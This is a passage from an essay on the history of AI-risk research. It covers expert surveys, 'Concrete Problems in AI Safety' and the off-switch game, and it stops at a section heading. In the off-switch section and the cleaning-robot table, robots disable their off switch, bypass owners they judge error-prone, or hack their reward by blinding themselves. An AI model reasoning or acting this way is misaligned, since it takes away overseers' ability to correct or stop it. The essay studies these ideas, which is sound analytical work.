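By 2015 journalists were contrasting AI researchers with famous outsiders. *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better", which appealed to "genuine A.I. researchers". Another magazine contrasted Ng, who built AI systems for a living, with Hawking and Elon Musk. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, criticised such articles for repeatedly quoting the same few sceptics and listed distinguished researchers who took superhuman AI seriously, including Russell, David McAllester of the AAAI panel, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning.

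The list disproved the claim that no real expert was concerned. It couldn't show how many experts were concerned, because the blogger had chosen people for their strong statements. It also mixed people who were afraid with people who were enthusiastic. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to surpass people and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. McAllester himself wrote that most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of real success in AI.

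Russell, by contrast, reported that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If he was right, something was discouraging them from speaking, as both the incentive and the identity explanations would predict. An anonymous survey could test his claim.

### The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, another member of the AAAI panel and by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the surveys of researchers that Bostrom had cited, and commissioned his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous question to 193 of its Fellows, who are recognised for contributing to the field over many years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we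 will achieve" it. Of the 80 Fellows who replied (41 per cent), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a description that covered 92.5 per cent of the replies.

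The magazine then printed a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI among those who were not. Bostrom, too, thought the typical expert forecast put too little weight on late dates. Dafoe and Russell suggested that the headline could equally well have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. They added that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify not worrying about climate change.

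Both readings fit the same 54 replies. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2500 had to choose the same answer. Etzioni's conclusion is reasonable if nothing useful can be done so early, since 25 years is a long time for someone deciding what to study next. But if learning to control such a machine will itself take 25 years, the same answer is a reason to begin at once. The two sides disagreed about how long the safety work would take and whether it could start yet, and Etzioni had not asked about either.

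Dafoe and Russell also cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But only 29 replied, and an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe. On average, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome an 8 per cent chance.

Etzioni replied in November that statements about AI risk should rest on data, and that his poll had provided some. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

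### Three surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran much larger surveys with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and these included direct questions about danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later rounds and compares them with the first. In 2016 and 2022 the researchers invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and offered each participant $50.

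| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 (22%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Even chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

For the second row, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 38 per cent gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Even so, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

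Grace and colleagues also asked three randomly chosen groups directly about the risk, with a different question for each group. The first group estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI systems, and the third estimated the probability that AI advances would cause it within 100 years. Each group's median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, and between 41 and 51 per cent of each group answered 10 per cent or more.

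The share of respondents who wanted AI safety research to have higher priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. The research in question covered AI risks of every kind. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the change is still too large to be chance. The 2022 survey closed in early August, almost four months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT and the publicity that followed cannot explain the rise.

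In 2023, 55 per cent of the same researchers said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many of them may have been thinking of films or newspaper stories. Still, a typical respondent also gave extinction or something like it a 5 per cent chance.

### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines would surpass people at everything. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money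 from funders connected with effective altruism. One of these funders, Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2023 survey together with the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The assumption that bothered Dietterich cannot account for the results, since the direct questions about extinction did not contain it and respondents gave slightly higher probabilities on those. Van Erven's complaint is more damaging. Extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction by AI, so it should get a lower probability than all kinds together, but the group asked about loss of control gave probabilities at least as high. Apparently few respondents were working through a chain of premises like Carlsmith's. Small changes of wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. The date by which respondents saw an even chance of full automation moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about every occupation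 instead of every task.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. They cite a 2022 study in which the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 per cent. The survey figures are best taken as evidence that many researchers did not regard the danger as absurd, but they are poor evidence of its size.

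The response rate was 15 per cent, so the people who replied might also differ from those who did not. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who ignored the invitation, suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard would be over-represented. Highly cited authors were less likely to reply, but this probably made little difference, because 56 per cent of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave the worst outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, against 58 per cent of all respondents. Most participants were not enthusiasts for the subject either, since only about a tenth had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

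These checks would not detect people like Dietterich, who left the survey because of its questions. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have given the worst outcome less than a 10 per cent chance, the share giving it at least 10 per cent would fall from 38 per cent to about 32 per cent. This modest correction does not account for the some 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

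### Asking what worries researchers most

The sharpest criticism came with a rival survey, whose results Karanam had already summarised. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that requests for probabilities of doom treat researchers as prophets and hide the variety of their concerns. In the summer of 2024 the team, from University College London, wrote to almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and the team analysed 4,260 replies. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

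Malicious use was the most common concern, at 11 per cent of the answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. About 3 per cent concerned existential risk, fewer than concerned the public's poor understanding of AI. Another 4 per cent concerned alignment and control, and 1 per cent human disempowerment, so a generous count of worries about loss of control comes to about 8 per cent.

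Karanam took this to mean that AI researchers are not concerned about existential risk, which repeats Etzioni's mistake. Someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey apparently did something like this. Asked about eleven possible problems, 86 per cent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh. The two surveys largely agree about which problems researchers consider most pressing. They differ in what their designers wanted to know, and each team had its own view. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, conclude that researchers and policymakers should work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

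Each team also had to decide who was an expert. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at the most prestigious technical venues, and Mitchell complained that this left out the conferences on AI ethics. The London team included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. A wider sample represents more of the people who work with AI, but a smaller share of them will have thought about how advanced systems might behave.

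Even specialists may not know the argument they are judging. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, after writing to 1,090. Instrumental convergence is a central step in the argument for loss of control, but 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (This figure matches the paper's table; the abstract gives a different one.) The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. Field infers that better explanations would help, but the pattern could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. A researcher may understand the idea that machines will resist being switched off without knowing its name. The sample was small, and most of its safety researchers came from a fellowship programme to which Field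 belonged.

By 2026 concern had become much more common, or at least more public. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35 per cent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 39 per cent said faster progress would. The comparison is rough because the 2023 question did not offer stopping as an answer.

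The people giving the warnings had also changed by 2026. In 2014, critics had discounted warnings from people they considered too far removed from AI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A sceptic could not dismiss Christiano as an outsider but could point to his employer, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise caution about assessments by people with a financial or political stake.

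### Important, but not yet worth working on

The surveys also asked about Russell's argument, which the researchers summarised as the claim that an advanced system will do what people literally ask for, even when they mean something else. In 2016, 39 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and by 2023, 54 per cent did. Far fewer can have been working on it, since anyone who was would presumably have thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10 per cent said they had.

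In 2016, 63 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought that working on Russell's problem at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 8 per cent thought it more valuable. In 2023 respondents rated the work more highly but still did not generally put it ahead of other problems. A majority also thought the problem harder than others in the field. These answers strongly support the judgement explanation, because researchers deterred mainly by incentives should have said in an anonymous survey that the work was valuable. They also complicate the charge of neglect, since computer scientists did little research relative to the importance they gave the problem, but perhaps not relative to the value they saw in working on it so early.

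A weaker version of the incentive explanation is still plausible. People learn what counts as valuable research partly from what their field rewards, and a problem with no benchmarks, reviewers or grants will look like a poor use of time. Respondents were also more willing to say that society should act than to rank the work highly themselves. In 2016, 49 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. Part of the difference arises because "safety research" covered far more than Russell's problem. The rest looks like the situation Critch and Krueger describe, where everyone would benefit from the work but no individual researcher has much reason to do it.

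The 2016 answers also give weaker support to the claim that the technology was too distant than Ng's comparison with Mars suggests. In aggregate, respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025, only nine years away. When asked about occupations instead, they gave the same chance by 2036. People who thought either date possible had some reason to want the work started, unless they also believed that nobody yet knew how to do it.

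After ChatGPT's release, researchers brought their forecasts forward but did not become more pessimistic. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people moved 13 years earlier. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, and the average fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The judgement explanation accounts for this well if researchers had neglected the risk because they thought such machines were far off. The incentive explanation also fits, because it does not depend on researchers changing their minds about the danger.

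## How catastrophe arguments became publishable papers

Many of the researchers surveyed in 2016 thought Russell's problem was important, but few thought it was worth working on yet. One practical obstacle was that hardly anyone had shown how to turn it into a paper, but two groups did so that year. In June, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, described accidents that ordinary learning systems might cause. In November, "The Off-Switch Game", by Russell and three colleagues, used a simple mathematical game to model when a machine would resist being switched off.

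### What a conference paper needs

A machine-learning paper normally defines a problem, proposes a method and reports a measurable result. A vision paper might propose a change to a network and report a lower error rate on ImageNet. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML asks for claims "supported by reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis". *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, reports which values 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers appealed to. Performance was the most common, appearing in 87 per cent of the papers, while 72 per cent appealed to quantitative evidence and 63 per cent to novelty. In the same sample, 98 per cent did not mention potential harm.

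In 2014 the catastrophe argument had no testable problem, method or result. Bostrom had defined superintelligence in words, but a reviewer could not test a program against the definition. Nobody had an algorithm to propose or a superhuman machine to test it on. A reviewer could reject a paper making the argument without dismissing the danger, because even a correct argument gave other researchers nothing to improve on.

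Theorists have more freedom. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, and it counts a new mathematical framework as a significant contribution. But a theorist must still state assumptions and prove something from them. A researcher worried about catastrophe could therefore look for a small version of the danger in existing systems, or simplify it until a proof was possible.

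### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues looked for danger in existing systems. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Accidents happen in every branch of engineering and do not require a superhuman machine.

The paper sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective function, the formula a learning system tries to maximise. The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it. Even with the right objective, the system may do damage while learning, or learn the wrong lesson from limited data. From these categories the paper draws five research problems, which it illustrates with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

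| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective omits things that people care about | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | The system finds a loophole in its objective | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can check the work only occasionally | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
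| Safe exploration | The system learns by trial, and some errors are costly | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Clean a factory by methods that are safe only in an office |

The vase example shows how a vague worry became a technical problem. A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. A more general solution is to penalise any change to the surroundings. The simplest version measures how much the room has changed from its original state, but a robot with this penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. This fails when doing nothing is dangerous, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

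Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, so that the robot would avoid situations in which it could easily do damage. An existing measure called empowerment captures how precisely an agent's actions can control its future situation, but it is a poor measure of danger. A robot with a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores only one bit, because it can only press the button or leave it alone. A robot penalised for empowerment might even break the vase now so that it couldn't break it later.

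These problems are small versions of the concerns in *Superintelligence*. A robot that stops people from moving the furniture is already interfering with them, and a penalty on influence is meant to prevent power-seeking. But a student can study these problems by simulating a room, trying out a penalty and counting how many vases the robot breaks.

Researchers soon did much the same. DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of very simple simulated environments. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one of its tasks as reaching a destination without changing anything irreversibly. By 2020, side effects had become a normal research problem, with shared tasks and previous results to beat. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites several earlier methods as well as the test environments.

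Amodei and colleagues gained this by setting the catastrophe argument aside. They wrote that public discussion had highlighted "extreme scenarios" such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, and that invoking these could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". This is boundary-work, and Edinburgh's anatomists made the same complaint about phrenology. Here, though, the people drawing the line took the danger seriously, and they put their own work on the scientific side. One of them, Paul Christiano, would warn of irreversible loss of control ten years later. They may have sincerely preferred to study the five problems in weak systems first, rather than been disguising their views, because they expected the problems to become more important as AI became more capable.

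*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says very little about loss of control. It mentions resistance to shutdown parenthetically, as "an interesting problem in its own right". The cleaning robot it uses as an example comes closest to working against people when it hides from them so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. The paper is about accidents, which are unintended, so it excludes misuse. Amodei and colleagues also left out privacy, fairness and economic effects, although they supported work on them. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey of AI safety covered more, including the monitoring of AI systems and their wider effects on society.

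The new framing also separated the research from the catastrophe argument that motivated some of the people doing it. Anyone who builds robots has reason to worry that one might put a wet mop in an electrical socket, and can work on all five problems while thinking the catastrophe argument absurd. The growth of this research therefore doesn't show that the field had accepted the argument. Success with an office robot also doesn't show that the same method will work on a machine that can outwit its owners.

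Amodei and colleagues wrote that side effects are much more likely in a complicated environment, and that a system may have to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward dangerously. They suggested this "may explain why these problems have received so little study in the past". If so, the experiments had to wait for the learning systems of the mid-2010s, which is consistent with the judgement explanation.

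### The off-switch game

In 1951 Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some critics of the catastrophe argument thought this would always be possible, because a machine would have no reason to resist unless someone programmed it to value its own survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had answered this in 2008 with the argument from instrumental convergence, which says that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Russell summarized this by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

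Both sides had argued informally. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, replaced their arguments with a decision problem for two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for the human. The human knows which it is, but the robot has only probabilities. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and it moves first. It has three options:

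- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose that a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It believes that this is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6, because the papers are rubbish, and −10 with probability 0.4, because the owner needs them. The expected values are:

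- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The owner lets the robot continue if the papers are rubbish, which gives the robot 10, and otherwise switches it off, so that it gets 0 instead of losing 10. Deferring to the owner therefore gives the robot 4 more on average than acting, because there is a 40 per cent chance that it avoids the loss of 10.

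Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human always makes the right choice, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot treats the human's attempt to switch it off as evidence that the action is a mistake. The reasoning is the same as in an older theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational person's expected result worse.

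The result is different for a robot that is certain of its goal. If it is sure that throwing out the papers is worth 10, it gets 10 by acting and at most 10 by deferring to its owner. The robot therefore gains nothing from the switch, and it does better to disable it if the owner might press it wrongly. This supports Omohundro's argument without assuming that the robot has a survival instinct.

### Where the result fails

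The robot's willingness to defer depends on its owner's judgement. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether or not the papers are rubbish. Deferring is now worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only if the owner is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10*e*, so it will bypass an owner who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. In this example, the robot defers only while it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is.

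Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they modelled human error more realistically, with people making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows better than the toddler what it is supposed to do. An overconfident machine would apply the same reasoning to adults. A robot also has less incentive to defer as it becomes more certain of what people want. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot may be so unsure that it asks permission for everything and is no use to anyone.

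A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the robot already aims to do what is best for the human and is only unsure what that is. Such a robot would be safe to switch off, but according to the catastrophe argument, nobody knows how to build one. A robot with a different aim would learn nothing useful from the human's hand on the switch and would treat it as an obstacle.

The game also leaves out any loss from waiting. If a delay lowered the payoff by more than 4 in the first example, the robot would do better to act immediately. The game assumes that the human understands what the robot is about to do and that the robot describes it truthfully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their game to the prisoner's dilemma, another simple model of complicated situations, and listed deception and physical coercion among the complications the game omits.

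Even so, the game improved the argument. Sceptics who say machines will have no reason to resist, and people who think resistance is inevitable, can now see which assumptions lead to resistance and which remove it. Other researchers can change an assumption and work out the consequences, as the 2017 paper did.

### Whether anyone could have done this earlier

Useful theoretical research on safety was possible before the technology existed, although Littman's comparison with airbags implied otherwise. The off-switch game uses probabilities, expected values and a choice between three options, all of which mathematicians had in the 1960s. I. J. Good published a well-known proof of the theorem about free information in 1967, two years after his paper on ultraintelligent machines, and could have worked out a version of the game without a computer.

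Some of the formal work came earlier. In 1969 McCarthy and a colleague described the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged, which Amodei and colleagues thought was related to side effects. In 2000 Ng and Russell published a paper on inferring an agent's goals. A 2012 ICML paper dealt with safe exploration, including how a learning agent can avoid states it cannot return from. Researchers could do all of this work without using deep learning or believing in catastrophe.

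Research on getting AI agents to accept being switched off began outside the universities. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, stated the "shutdown problem" in mathematical form. They tried to add something to an agent's existing goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who were academics, describe the result as disappointing because at best the agent became indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Within about two years, they improved on it by making the agent uncertain of its goal, which solved a version of the problem.

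Russell had been working on the inference of goals since at least 2000, but he applied the idea to an off switch only in 2016, after becoming publicly concerned about the danger. His view of which question mattered had changed, while the techniques he needed had been available throughout. This counts against the claim that the problem was unworkable, although it doesn't show why other theorists ignored it. They may have seen no reward in working on it, or judged superhuman machines too distant to justify even theoretical work.

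It is harder to say whether an earlier start would have helped. The theorem concerns robots with explicit probabilities about what people want. Companies do not build today's language models that way, so it gives their engineers little direct guidance. Work closer to existing systems has had far more practical effect. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described a method for training a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. The method addressed the problem of scalable oversight, because people had to judge only a small part of what the system did. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT. This supports those who preferred to wait for the technology, at least if they were waiting to do experiments. But the method also made language models much more useful and easier to sell, so it is debatable whether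 it reduced the danger.

### An agenda about extinction

In *ARCHES*, published in June 2020, Critch and Krueger organised a technical agenda around human extinction, which Amodei and colleagues had avoided doing. They chose extinction over lesser catastrophes because it is a fairly concrete outcome that almost everyone wants to prevent. *ARCHES* describes 29 research directions and explains how each might help and how each might do harm, for example if someone deployed the results too early.

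"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, centres on the concept of prepotence. A prepotent AI system is one whose deployment would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and which people could not stop. Such a system would not need human-level or general intelligence, so the definition avoids disputes about when machines will match people at everything. It also covers more than one kind of disaster, since developers might deploy a prepotent system without realising what it was, or might recognise the danger and deploy it anyway.

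Critch and Krueger sort the research directions by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. With one person and one system, the research concerns whether the person can understand, instruct and control the system, including how to shut it down. With several people, it must also address how they can share control. When there are several systems as well, each may obey its owner while their combined behaviour harms everyone. Perfect obedience would not stop rival developers from neglecting safety as they race each other, or people from gradually losing skills as they depend on machines. The off-switch game, which has one human and one robot, does not cover these dangers.

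Critch and Krueger acknowledged that computer scientists were already working on many of the 29 subjects for other reasons. Their best argument for mentioning extinction is that it gives researchers a reason to study which methods will still work on more capable systems. A method that works on today's systems but fails on more capable ones "could yield a false sense of security", they wrote. Someone who is only trying to make a product safe this year has little reason to study that.

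*ARCHES* does not argue that extinction is likely, and Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems of 2020 posed no such risk. They claimed that no technical agenda had discussed extinction risk explicitly and at length, but a small technical literature on superhuman machines already existed. They list five earlier agendas, including a 2014 document called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. *ARCHES* runs to more than a hundred pages, too long for any machine-learning conference, and Critch and Krueger released it online.

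### Asking authors to write about harm

Twelve people wrote the 2018 appeal from the ACM Future of Computing Academy that Critch and Krueger quoted, and later reissued it as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They wanted reviewers to require both papers and grant proposals to discuss harms as well as benefits. For example, a researcher who automates a common task would have to discuss the people who now do it for a living.

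Under the proposal, conferences would still publish papers that did more harm than good, but Hecht and colleagues thought universities should count a pattern of such research against candidates for jobs or tenure. They wanted reviewers to be much stricter with grant proposals, because researchers have no right to public money for work that hurts the public.

They expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. They also expected some authors to copy standard phrases, and thought even this would be better than silence.

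Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should at first discuss any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. By 2018 the press had covered extinction by AI heavily, so the suggestion, read strictly, would have included it in papers about very general AI systems. Their own examples were more immediate, such as low pay for online piecework, the energy use of blockchains and the spread of false information.

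In 2020 NeurIPS became the first major machine-learning conference to require every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it was not applicable. The rule affected more than 9,000 submissions.

### What the authors wrote

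In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. The average length was 169 words, and the shortest statements were just "Not applicable". About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, including a quarter of theory papers and 1 per cent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Words for positive things appeared more often than words for negative ones, although Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. They also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half had spent less than one.

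None of the studies of these statements reports how many mentioned extinction or loss of control, but their counts suggest that very few did. Ashurst and colleagues list the thirty most frequent words that they considered relevant to society, including "privacy" (403 appearances), "biases" (334) and "fairness" (243). The list ends with "safety" (202) and includes no word for catastrophe or extinction. Any such word must therefore have appeared less often than "safety", which also covers ordinary matters such as road accidents.

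For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements. They found concerns about bias in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment in 10 per cent and labour in 6 per cent. Catastrophic harm was not among the themes they identified.

This silence is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. NeurIPS had asked authors about the consequences of their own paper, and a slightly faster optimisation method has no obvious connection with human extinction. An author could take the danger seriously and still have nothing honest to say about it there. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, is stronger evidence. It belonged to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, and according to Ashurst and colleagues it discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.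 Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, co-wrote the paper, but even its statement concentrated on near-term harms.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year and replaced it with a checklist about responsible research. According to NeurIPS (2021), the organisers developed the checklist with dozens of researchers and with experts in AI ethics. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. They could now answer no, and any discussion counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page. But the conference could now reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

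About 90 per cent of the 2020 papers attempted to discuss their effects on society. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found such a discussion in 768 of the 2021 papers, or 33 per cent. The two figures come from studies that used different methods, but the difference is too large to be mainly an effect of method. Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and could have missed some discussions, but they found none when they checked a dozen of the papers without those phrases.

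Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 statements closely. In 14 per cent, the authors worried about malicious users, who might for example make deepfakes or spy on people. In one, the authors said the work could help someone develop biochemical weapons, the nearest thing to a catastrophe that Liu and colleagues describe. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 11 per cent of the statements, and had put one into practice in 2 per cent. In 36 per cent they discussed benefits, sometimes only benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harm.

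The drop fits the incentive explanation well, because the rules had changed, while researchers' beliefs about the harm of their work can hardly have changed that much in a year. The identity explanation can't account for all of the silence, because researchers also stopped writing about privacy and bias, which nobody associates with science fiction, as soon as they were free to. Part of the neglect of catastrophic risk was therefore a neglect of harm in general, which AI ethics researchers also had reason to complain about. The rule changed what people wrote at the end of a project, but there is no sign that it changed which projects they chose.

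Jessica Hullman, who worked on both studies of samples, argued similarly in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) that researchers have no established way to think about ethical problems early enough to change direction. Hullman suggested discussing them in the related work section, which some authors write early, but doubted that this would make much difference in many cases.

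### What the conferences require in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts. Authors have to say whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. The guidelines, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), give disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions, privacy and security as examples of harm. Authors can answer no and give a reason. In the statistics paper *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), the authors answered that they had briefly discussed a benefit and "did not address any negative societal impacts".

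Under the code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, researchers should consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to "harm, injure or kill people", including through side effects and misuse, and whether it could cause serious accidents. The code does not mention loss of control or extinction, and its broad wording covers them only for an author who already considers them foreseeable.

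ICML requires an impact statement in every paper, outside the page limit, but it supplies a standard text that authors may copy. This text says that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hecht and colleagues had predicted and discouraged such phrases. ICML's programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The main language technology conferences use a checklist based largely on the NeurIPS one, and ACL Rolling Review, which manages their reviewing, also expects authors to discuss their papers' limitations and effects on society.

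None of these conferences requires authors to address catastrophe directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed a questionnaire for researchers who want to do so. Its questions cover how the work might reduce existential risk and in what future scenario it could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life". Making the questionnaire compulsory would probably produce more boilerplate, since for most papers nobody knows the answers.

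Researchers have more room to write about catastrophe than they had in 2014. ICML lists safety among its topics, and the number of safety papers has grown since ChatGPT. In April 2026 NeurIPS announced a choice of contribution types, including "Concept & Feasibility" for ideas too large to validate in a single paper, although reviewers still expect strong support for every claim. Both conferences also accept position papers, which NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* places in a separate track. ICML requires position papers to argue for a view and sends those that only describe technical research back to the main track. Researchers can now submit the catastrophe argument, or a rebuttal of it, to a leading machine-learning conference without first recasting it as a theorem or a practical problem such as the behaviour of a cleaning robot.

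## Grants for AI safety research, from a 2015 gift to government programmes

A professor with a publishable problem still needs grants to pay doctoral students, and before 2015 hardly anyone funded academic research on catastrophic risk from AI. The first grants created a rough natural experiment. If incentives had been holding researchers back, those who already thought the danger serious should have started working on it once funding was available. But researchers could also take the money and relabel their existing work as safety research. The two responses are hard to tell apart because researchers chose whether to apply and funders did not award grants at random.

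### The 2015 grants

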